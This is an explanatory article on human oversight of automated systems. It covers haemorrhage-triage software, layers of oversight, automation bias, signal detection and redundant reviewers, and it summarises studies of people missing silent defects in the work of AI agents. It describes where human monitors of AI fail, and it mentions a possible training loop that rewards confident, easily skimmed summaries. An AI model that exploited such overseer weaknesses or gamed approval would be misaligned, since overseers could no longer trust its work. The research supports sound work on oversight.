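# Human Oversight of Complex Automated Systems: Team Structure and Delegated Authority

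## What does it mean for a person to oversee an automated system?

Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring a system and intervening in it to reduce the likelihood and severity of harm. The person who does this work is the overseer. Pilots oversee autopilots, control-room operators oversee power plants, and software engineers oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device's independent performance of a function that a human formerly carried out. Concern about the overseer's job predates today's AI. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Whether a person can do such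 a job well depends partly on how many people they work with, what those people know, how far they all trust one another, and who has the authority to decide.

### A tool that flags bleeding in the brain

A patient comes to an emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan of the head. Software analyses the images and, if it finds signs of bleeding, moves the scan up the reading list. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, then reads the scan, decides whether there is bleeding, and signs the report that the emergency team acts on.

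US regulation gives the software a small role in this. Under the rule for triage software in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, these tools do not remove scans from the queue or mark a location on the image, and ordinary reading remains the default for every case. (A separate rule covers software that shows the suspected location.) The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2023) cleared one such triage tool on the conditions that it never lowers a scan's priority and that its results are not used to rule out a bleed.

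The software can change the order in which the radiologist reads scans, and the radiologist can change the diagnosis, but neither can change the software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through a version of this case in which that power belongs to people less directly involved in reading the scan. A senior radiologist audits the reports, and a clinical safety officer watches for decline in the tool's accuracy. A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it.

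*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) compares a commercial tool with the residents (doctors in specialist training) who write the first report on each emergency scan at Geneva University Hospitals. The tool ran for three months, and nobody who read the scans saw its output. Of 2,153 scans, 331 showed a haemorrhage according to the final report of a fully qualified radiologist. The software missed 53 of these and the residents missed 12. The software flagged six of the residents' twelve misses, but it also raised 101 false alarms, about a third of them over harmless thickening of the membrane around the brain. These counts measure what an overseer would have had to correct, but not whether one would have corrected it. The software was also an early version.

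### The loop and the layers

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. A colleague who happens to notice an error is not yet overseeing the system. It is less clear whether a system's users count as overseers. Gaube and colleagues treat the wearer of an automated insulin pump as taking part in its real-time oversight, whereas Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on the seminar that led to the framework, do not count patients who use mental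 health chatbots as overseers.

Oversight is a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Suppose the tool flags a bright patch near the base of the skull as a bleed. The radiologist recognises a calcified artery and considers that, if the flag stood, the patient would be treated for a bleed they do not have. She decides to overrule the flag and writes her report to reflect that. Her intervention changes the situation, and she continues monitoring. If the same mistake appears in scan after scan, correcting individual reports will not stop it, so she reports the pattern to someone who can alter the tool.

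That handing-on is why Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, each with its own loop. Applied to the haemorrhage tool, they look like this:

| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | Each scan and the tool's output on it | This patient's report and how urgently others act on it |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of disagreement and incident reports, for instance weekly or monthly | The model, its interface, staff training, the range of patients; they can also suspend the tool |
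| Compliance | Compliance officers and regulators | Audits and reports of adverse events | Permission to use the tool, including orders to retrain or withdraw it |

The layers are roles, and one person can hold several. The radiologist both uses the tool and oversees it in real time. Langer and colleagues report that the European Union's AI Act uses a narrower idea of oversight, in which someone able to stop a high-risk system or override its output oversees it while it is in use.

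The systemic layer depends heavily on the real-time one. The correct answer is not known for every scan on the day, so *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, from five radiological societies, recommends comparing the tool's output with the radiologist's final report as a stand-in for accuracy. There is little practical experience with this. The Mayo Clinic team that has put 17 imaging algorithms into practice since 2019 turned to closer monitoring only recently, and *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) found few published accounts to learn from. The comparison also comes only after the radiologist has reported. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes a second model that checks a haemorrhage detector as it runs. The aim is to tell the physician how much confidence each prediction deserves.

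### Three aims, each harder than the last

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly ambitious meanings of "reducing harm." In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, if the images never reach the server, the radiologist reads them without help. She must know what is going on well enough to take over safely. Error detection is harder because the system is still running and its output looks normal. The overseer has to notice that a particular output is wrong and decide whether to override it. The most demanding aim is synergy, in which the person overrides wrong outputs and accepts right ones so reliably that the two together do better than either alone.

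The Geneva counts illustrate how hard synergy is. A resident who accepted every correct flag and rejected every false one would have missed six haemorrhages instead of twelve. But the residents raised only about eight false alarms themselves, so roughly a hundred of the software's flags contradicted a resident's reading, and only six of those were right. A resident who ignored the tool in every disagreement would have been right about 94% of the time, but would have gained nothing from it.

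Practising radiologists report something close to that policy. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used a different haemorrhage tool in a national remote-reading service. Half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, and two trusted it when it disagreed. The survey measured attitudes, not behaviour, and a radiologist who distrusts a flag may still take a second look because of it. Even so, a tool that radiologists trust only when it agrees with them can add little to what they would have found alone.

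### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what has to be true of a person for their oversight to reduce risk. Their answer has four conditions, which they hold to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

- *Causal power.* Some action open to the person would really make a difference to the system or its effects.
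- *Epistemic access.* The person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control.* The person can choose that action and carry it through.
- *Fitting intentions.* The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other legitimate interests their due.

The argument is conceptual and doesn't rest on an experiment. If any one of the four conditions is missing, harm can occur despite the overseer, whereas nothing obvious would keep the overseer from preventing it if all four are met. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, since a factory robot may need a stop button while an admissions tool may need only a committee free to disregard it. Because they also don't specify how much of each condition is enough in a given setting, the scheme is better for explaining why a particular arrangement fails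 than for certifying that one works.

Much of an overseer's self-control depends on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Sleep deprivation has the same effect. Circumstances also affect an overseer's intentions. A hiring manager who must both invite the best candidates and correct an AI system's unfairness may find that the two duties conflict. An overseer who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 21 of the 65 radiologists said they felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the tool. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops and job design research, adds that satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely, though designers cannot keep out a person with a conflicting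 interest.

Two invented cases, both set in the same hospital, put the conditions to work.

A radiologist on the night shift notices that the tool has been marking calcium as blood since the scanner settings changed. She fully understands the fault and can overrule the tool in her own reports, so she has causal power for her own patients. But she cannot switch the tool off, and doctors at other sites keep receiving the same false alarms. With respect to those alarms, she is what Sterz and colleagues call a mere observer. A button for reporting faults would not improve her position if nobody read the reports. It would be a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that does not work.

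The clinical lead can suspend the tool with one phone call, but his monthly dashboard shows a single figure for sensitivity, the share of real haemorrhages that the tool detects. In Geneva that figure was 84 per cent, although sensitivity varied widely by type of bleeding. The tool caught nearly 98 per cent of cases with several types of bleeding at once, but under 59 per cent of subdural haemorrhages, which lie between the brain and its outer membrane, and only two of the eight long-standing ones. A lead who sees only the overall figure has no reason to suspend the tool, even though he has the power to do so.

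Neither of them can effectively oversee the whole tool alone, but together they have the knowledge and power to do so. Sterz and colleagues defined oversight for individuals and left out group responsibility for simplicity, though they noted that others could extend the definition. Gaube and colleagues allow one layer to send information or a request for action to another, which could connect the two people here. In this hospital, that works only if the radiologist makes a report, the report reaches the lead, and he believes it.

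### How much the machine does

An overseer's task also depends on how much of the work the machine does and how independently it does it. The best-known scale for describing this goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles. In the ten-level form that later writers use, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and reports only when its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

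A single number on a scale cannot fully describe a machine that does only part of a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The haemorrhage tool collects and analyses the images with no human help. For the diagnosis, it only notifies the radiologist of a suspected haemorrhage, and she decides and acts. For the reading list, it also decides and acts, since it moves the scan up by itself. The same tool is therefore near the bottom of the scale for the diagnosis and near the top for the order of the reading list.

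By contrast, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* examines software for the United Kingdom that would report normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. Here the machine would also decide and act, so nobody would oversee it in real time. Less obviously, hospitals would lose a quality check, because they check quality by comparing readings that disagree, and without a radiologist's reading there is nothing to compare. The proposed remedy is to have radiologists report a random sample of the films that the software has called normal. Parasuraman and colleagues had pointed out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and here it also changes the work of people who never handled the individual films.

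Some researchers dispute the use of such scales to guide design. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a defence of the scales by the engineer David Kaber, question whether the scales predict how people will perform with highly automated systems. Their objection is a reason not to infer from "level 6" how well an overseer will cope, but the scales can still be used to state who does what.

### Trust, delegation, authority and responsibility

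Delegation is giving another person or a machine the authority to make a class of decisions, as the hospital does when it lets software reorder the reading list. Authority is the right to make a decision. Formal authority is the recognised right, while real authority is effective control over the outcome, which often lies with whoever has the information. A person is morally responsible for an outcome, in the sense that Sterz and colleagues use, if they had causal power over it, enough knowledge of the situation, and self-control.

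Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to what another person or a machine does, and it is calibrated when it matches how reliable that person or machine is. Overseers can trust too much or too little. Most of the 65 radiologists whom Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed tended to be suspicious of the tool, but four said they tended to look less thoroughly at a scan once the tool had labelled it negative. Others may have done the same without noticing, and a survey can't count them.

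## Why do people miss the failures of a system that usually works?

The four radiologists who said they look less thoroughly at a scan that software has labelled negative were describing a problem that Bainbridge (1983) identified in process plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a plant partly because they regard its operators as unreliable, but they leave those operators the jobs that nobody knew how to automate, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Both jobs depend on knowledge and skill that operators used to gain by running the plant themselves, so automation makes them harder.

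People struggle to pay attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge put the limit of effective attention at about half an hour, however motivated the person. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Requiring operators to keep a log helps little, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, keeping the readings normal until the fault is beyond control.

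An operator who does notice the fault still needs to know what the plant is doing. In manually run plants, operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching hasn't developed that understanding, and an emergency may leave no time to develop it. Human factors researchers say this person is "out of the loop" and has lost situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening and what it means. In an experiment that automated a navigation task with an expert system, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the system failed. Their awareness had most likely dropped because they had gone from working on the task to passively receiving the system's results.

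The operator must then act, possibly for the first time in months. A practised operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. It is then hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the last correction. Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

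Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies, and not all of it applies to every overseer. The radiologist with the haemorrhage tool still reads every scan, so she stays in practice, and she doesn't have to take over within seconds. But Bainbridge also argues that if a hospital or a plant installs a computer because it decides better than people do, the person who has to judge whether its decisions are acceptable has "an impossible task", and this does apply to the radiologist.

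### The same events, with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested whether an automated aid makes people less watchful. In the first study in her report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, 80 students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

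Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 properly. It failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. On the six unannounced events, aided students missed 2.44 on average and unaided students 0.18. Yet the aided group did better overall:

| Average number of correct responses | Aided | Unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
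| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka also gives the aided group's accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65 per cent, but her average of 2.44 missed events implies about 59 per cent. The overall score supports the lower figure. Missing 2.44 unannounced events leaves 3.56 right, and the aided students' 3.92 commission errors on the six events with wrong instructions leave 2.08 right. Adding these to 83.03 gives exactly the overall score of 88.67.

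These commission errors are perhaps more surprising than the omissions, because the correct information was on the screen and the students knew it was reliable. Only one student made none, and 23 per cent followed the aid all six times. They did so even though the group underestimated the aid's reliability, believing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. A later study in the same report, which compared one-person and two-person crews, found that teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no detectable effect on omission errors.

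An organisation that looked only at the total number of correct responses would install this aid, and for most purposes that would be the right decision. But people do worse with the aid on the few events where the human is the only safeguard. If those events are the dangerous ones, five more correct responses in every hundred may not make up for that loss. The participants were students in a single session, though, and their aid failed on 12 events in 100, far more often than most employers would tolerate.

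### Why rarer faults can be harder to catch

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, helps to explain what happens as a system improves. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 10 (1 per cent) are faulty. She flags 70 per cent of the faulty ones (her hit rate) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 990 good ones (her false-alarm rate), so she catches 7 faults and raises about 50 false alarms. Then the developers improve the system until only 0.1 per cent of its outputs are faulty, while the reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

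| Per 1,000 outputs | 1% faulty | 0.1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 10 | 1 |
| Faults caught, on average | 7 | 0.7 |
| Faults missed, on average | 3 | 0.3 |
| False alarms | about 50 | about 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 1.4% |

The improved system is safer because a tenth as many faults get past the reviewer. But she now raises about 71 false alarms for each fault she catches, up from seven. If every flag takes a colleague half an hour to check, someone will soon ask her to raise fewer.

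She can do that by demanding stronger evidence before she flags anything. The theory treats this threshold as separate from d′, her ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. In the simplest version of the theory, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Her d′ is therefore 0.52 − (−1.65) = 2.17. If she cuts her false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent and her d′ stays the same, z(hit rate) becomes 2.17 − 2.58 = −0.41, so her hit rate is 34 per cent. She now raises five false alarms per 1,000 outputs instead of 50, but she misses two faults out of three.

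The result of this calculation holds even if the reviewer is diligent and well trained. The calculation leaves out the effects Bainbridge described. A reviewer whose attention drifts, or who sees one fault in every 1,000 outputs and forgets what faults look like, will also have a lower d′.

### Looking without seeing

The students who made errors by following Skitka's aid might not have checked their gauges. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people checked. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule and to diagnose its faults. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. A quarter of the students worked unaided. The rest had one of three aids. The first gave a diagnosis, the second also listed the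 actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student confirmed.

Over three blocks of work, each aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Manzey and colleagues had warned the students to check each diagnosis, but 18 of the 42 with an aid accepted the wrong one. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly.

Seven of the 18 had skipped a necessary check. Researchers call this complacency, meaning that people withdraw attention from a task the machine seems to be handling. Parasuraman and Manzey had argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention links them. But the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, and accepted its diagnosis anyway. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it did not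 slow down. Manzey and colleagues suggest, after a second experiment, that some people discount a reading that contradicts the aid and others look at it without taking it in. A record that overseers opened the right file is therefore weak evidence that they are checking the system.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

In the same experiment, students with the most automated aid identified faults in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two aided groups, and they accepted the wrong diagnosis no more often. But in the last block, when everyone had to work without an aid, they kept the oxygen level in range slightly less well than they had at the start, while the other two aided groups improved, presumably through practice. Manzey and colleagues call the signs of this effect weak.

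Two of the three then helped pool 18 experiments, including their own, that compared different degrees of automation. The more of the task the machine did, the better people performed while it worked (rank correlation 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match) and the worse they performed when it failed and they had to take over (−0.34). Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. It was sharpest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action.

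Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks. In the one study of air traffic controllers, the degree of automation made no measurable difference to performance, workload or situation awareness. Among licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, more automation improved situation awareness and left routine performance and workload unchanged. Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the trade-off on expert nuclear operators and found no effect (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accept that no effect appeared but deny that the study properly tested for one.

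Wrong advice has misled professionals as well as newly trained people. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pilots used aids that identified ice on the aircraft. These pilots made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when the aid was right and fewer when it was wrong, and wrong advice harmed their decisions more when the aid also recommended what to do. However, the evidence that automation weakens recovery from a breakdown comes mainly from newly trained people, and the question is still open for experts.

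### People who check AI

An overseer can also reject correct output. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly with AI that predates chatbots. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Combining them improved results when the person was better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. An organisation may therefore get worse results by adding a human check to an AI system that outperforms its staff.

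The same pattern appears with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters also test the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the three researchers checked only small samples of the work. Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, not a demonstrated cause. The averages also mix many kinds of collaboration, so they do not directly measure how well people catch an AI system's mistakes.

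*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people catch errors that automatic checks miss. In the study, 36 people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others, so the problem was visible. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that passed them. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

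Time spent predicted whether participants fixed a silent defect much better than confidence did. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The agent was also wrong in four of the six tasks, so participants missed most of its silent defects even though it was not a system that usually works.

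A better display can help people find errors faster without making their judgments much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested several displays for an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. With the original display, a long list of the agent's steps, ten of twelve attempts to work out a family's savings on aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. In another task, one participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held two. The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained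 that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

These studies are small and use assigned tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that research on overseeing AI is mostly theory or artificial checking exercises like these, and that researchers have only begun to look at how people oversee AI at work. Developers who know their own code may catch more failures than these participants did, or they may catch fewer because their agents fail less often and they have other work to do.

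### Does overseeing AI wear down the overseer?

Experiments that last an afternoon cannot show how years of overseeing an automated system affect a person. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI, including overseeing it, weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

Experiments have repeatedly shown people following wrong advice, as Skitka's students did, but the evidence for a lasting loss of ability is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links AI use to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill, including a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. They present that last result as initial evidence, and it concerns writing essays rather than overseeing agents. Their evidence about people who supervise coding agents comes largely from developers' own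 accounts of tedium and growing distance from the code. One of twelve AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed likewise said that her coding skills were "getting rusty". Such reports are a reason to look for skill loss, but they don't measure it. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their estimates don't show how working with AI affects skills over the long term, and Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on the question.

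The slogan also conflates checking the machine with no longer doing the work that checking replaced. Bainbridge attributes the loss of skill to the latter, so a developer who reviews an agent's code in the morning and writes her own in the afternoon might lose very little skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop inferred from these findings. Developers often train AI systems on users' approval. A tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, so training rewards confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next overseer less careful. Each step is plausible, and there is evidence that people prefer models that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues call the loop as a whole only potential.

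They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. Overseeing an agent is therefore harder, but people may still be able to learn it. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their results, though their confidence hardly changed.

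Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that would give overseers more practice. One is regular work without AI, much like Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. Another is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. In the worked example, nine planted faults per 1,000 outputs would bring the fault rate back to 1 per cent, and one flag in eight would again be correct. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Telling the reviewer afterwards which faults were planted might avoid this, since she could then judge the system by its real faults.

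## Do two overseers catch more than one?

Manual practice and planted faults are meant to improve a single overseer. Many organisations add another overseer instead. Two radiologists read the same mammogram, two nurses work out the same dose, and two pilots watch the same autopilot. Human redundancy means giving the same check to two or more people so that one may catch what another misses. Engineers duplicate machine parts for the same reason: if each of two independent components has a one in ten chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a hundred. This calculation depends on the failures being independent, and people who share a check often don't fail independently.

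### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose one person catches 70 per cent of faults. If a second person is equally good and misses faults independently of the first, both miss a given fault with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the pair catches 91 per cent. A third such person raises this to 97.3 per cent. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, works through these numbers and warns that people doing redundant work are rarely independent.

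The real figure may be lower partly because both people tend to miss the same faults. The correlation r between their misses is 0 when they miss faults independently and 1 when they always miss the same ones. If each misses a share q of the faults, both miss a fault with probability q² + r·q(1 − q). With q = 0.3 and r = 0.5, that is 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195, so the pair catches 80.5 per cent. The second person finds only 35 per cent of what the first one missed, instead of the 70 per cent they would find if r were 0.

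The other reason is social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. If each person's detection rate falls by a quarter, from 70 to 52.5 per cent, and their misses stay independent, the pair catches about 77 per cent. With both problems at once, the pair does worse than one person working alone.

| | Each person catches | Together they catch |
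|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 70% | 70% |
| Two people, independent misses | 70% | 91% |
| Two people, correlated misses (r = 0.5) | 70% | 80.5% |
| Two people, a quarter less detection each, independent misses | 52.5% | 77% |
| Two people, a quarter less detection each, correlated misses (r = 0.5) | 52.5% | 65% |

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5 per cent of good outputs and either one's flag counts, two independent reviewers together flag nearly 10 per cent of them.

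Two people's misses can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because some faults are harder to spot than others. Suppose each person misses 10 per cent of the easy faults and 50 per cent of the hard ones, and there are equally many of each. Each person then misses 30 per cent overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 9 per cent of faults. In fact both miss 1 per cent of the easy faults and 25 per cent of the hard ones, or 13 per cent overall. Software engineers met the same problem when they had separate programmers write several versions of one program as a safeguard. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an experiment that put 27 such versions through a million tests each and found that they failed together much more often than independent programs would.

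Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure this overlap before they adopt a language model as a second check on diagnosis. The hospital would record each doctor's diagnosis before the doctor sees the model's, run the model on the same cases, and count the cases that both got wrong. In their invented example, the doctors are wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases and the model in 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases, but the audit shows 1.5 per cent. When errors are this rare, a correlation of only about 0.1 is enough to roughly double the overlap.

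Showing that errors are independent also takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. Even two checks with truly independent errors would pass this test in only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals will have 20,000 cases where the correct answer is reliably known, so most will have to judge independence from how the two checks work.

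### Watching the same system together

Skitka repeated her flight simulation with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. An automated aid in the simulation sometimes failed to announce an event or gave a wrong instruction. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the individuals. Across all the conditions, they missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Two independent watchers who each missed that many would together have missed about 0.6.

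Skitka also told some participants that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and showed some of them the word "Verify" each time it gave one. Neither measure made a detectable difference. Only the training described in the previous section helped, by reducing commission errors. Skitka recorded errors but not who had looked at what, so her results can't show whether the partners loafed or overlooked the same events. The co-pilots' arithmetic may also have distracted them.

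Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured how often people checked an automated system when working alone or with a partner. Their 36 participants supervised the automatic control of a simulated chemical plant while doing two other tasks. The automation made 144 decisions, and participants could verify each one by opening two readings. People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average. Those who believed they shared the job with a partner checked 85, a quarter fewer, and the gap widened during the session. Counting decisions checked by at least one partner, pairs covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. The experiment had so few pairs that it could easily have missed a modest gain. But if both partners had checked as often as the people working alone, they would have covered roughly 137.

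The automation never failed in that experiment, but it did in two later ones reported by Cymek (2018) in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score detected 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Even with their detections combined, these pairs did no better than individuals. Pairs who expected to hear afterwards how each of them had performed monitored about as well as people working alone, and their combined score was higher than an individual's. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), the prospect of individual feedback also reduced loafing.

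Psychologists have found that people loaf more when nobody can identify their contribution, when their partner does the task well, and when their contribution duplicates someone else's. A redundant check duplicates another person's work by design, and organisations usually choose reliable people to do it. The easiest of these conditions to change is whether each person's contribution can be identified.

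A drop in effort does the most harm where one person would have done well alone. Suppose a person catches eight faults in nine when working alone, but a quarter fewer, six in nine, when sharing the task. If two such people miss faults independently, they both miss one fault in nine. The pair therefore catches eight in nine, the same as one person working alone. In the chemical plant, one diligent person could have verified almost every decision, so a second had little to add.

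### Checking one after the other

When people check in sequence, the organisation can let the second person see what the first one found or keep the second check blind. Cymek and Manzey compared the two arrangements in 2022, again with participants who had other tasks to do. When the check was blind, neither inspector loafed. When second inspectors could see the verdicts of a partner who was nearly always right, they verified far less than people working alone and missed more defects, and they didn't put the effort they saved into their other tasks. In both versions, pairs still found more defects than individuals did.

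Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the other tasks. Participants searched noisy images resembling mammograms for the letter E, which appeared 36 times in 320 images, often alongside harmless Fs. They uncovered each image bit by bit with the mouse, so Cymek could record how long and how thoroughly they searched. In the blind version, people working alone found 39.8 per cent of the targets and pairs found 70.9 per cent. Two people searching independently at the solo rate would together find about 64 per cent, so there was no sign of loafing. Pairs averaged 3.0 false alarms per session, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

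In the non-blind version, the second inspectors saw marks they believed the first inspector had made. Cymek had scripted the marks to be perfect for three-quarters of the session and then to stop, leaving nine targets unmarked.

| Non-blind experiment | Working alone | Inspecting first | Inspecting second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| False alarms in the whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
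| Targets found, of the last nine | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The second inspectors searched for less time than the first and rarely marked anything that wasn't a target. Cymek suggests they saw their job as a quick check. But the second inspectors didn't search significantly less than people working alone, so part of the gap may come from first inspectors working harder because a colleague would see their marks.

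Pairs still found 6.1 of the last nine targets, nearly twice as many as one person. Two people together spent about twice as long on each image, and over the session they uncovered 98 per cent of its area, compared with 89 per cent for one person. The task was also so hard that one person missed most of the targets. This is the opposite of the chemical plant, and it is probably the main reason a second inspector helped even when she hurried. However, Cymek formed these pairs afterwards by combining people's results, so no second inspector saw a real partner's marks. Real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets, and a second inspector who noticed this might have searched harder.

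Evidence from real screening also favours blind checks a little. Cymek cites a Dutch breast-screening study in which blind double reading found slightly more cancers than non-blind reading, with slightly more false alarms.

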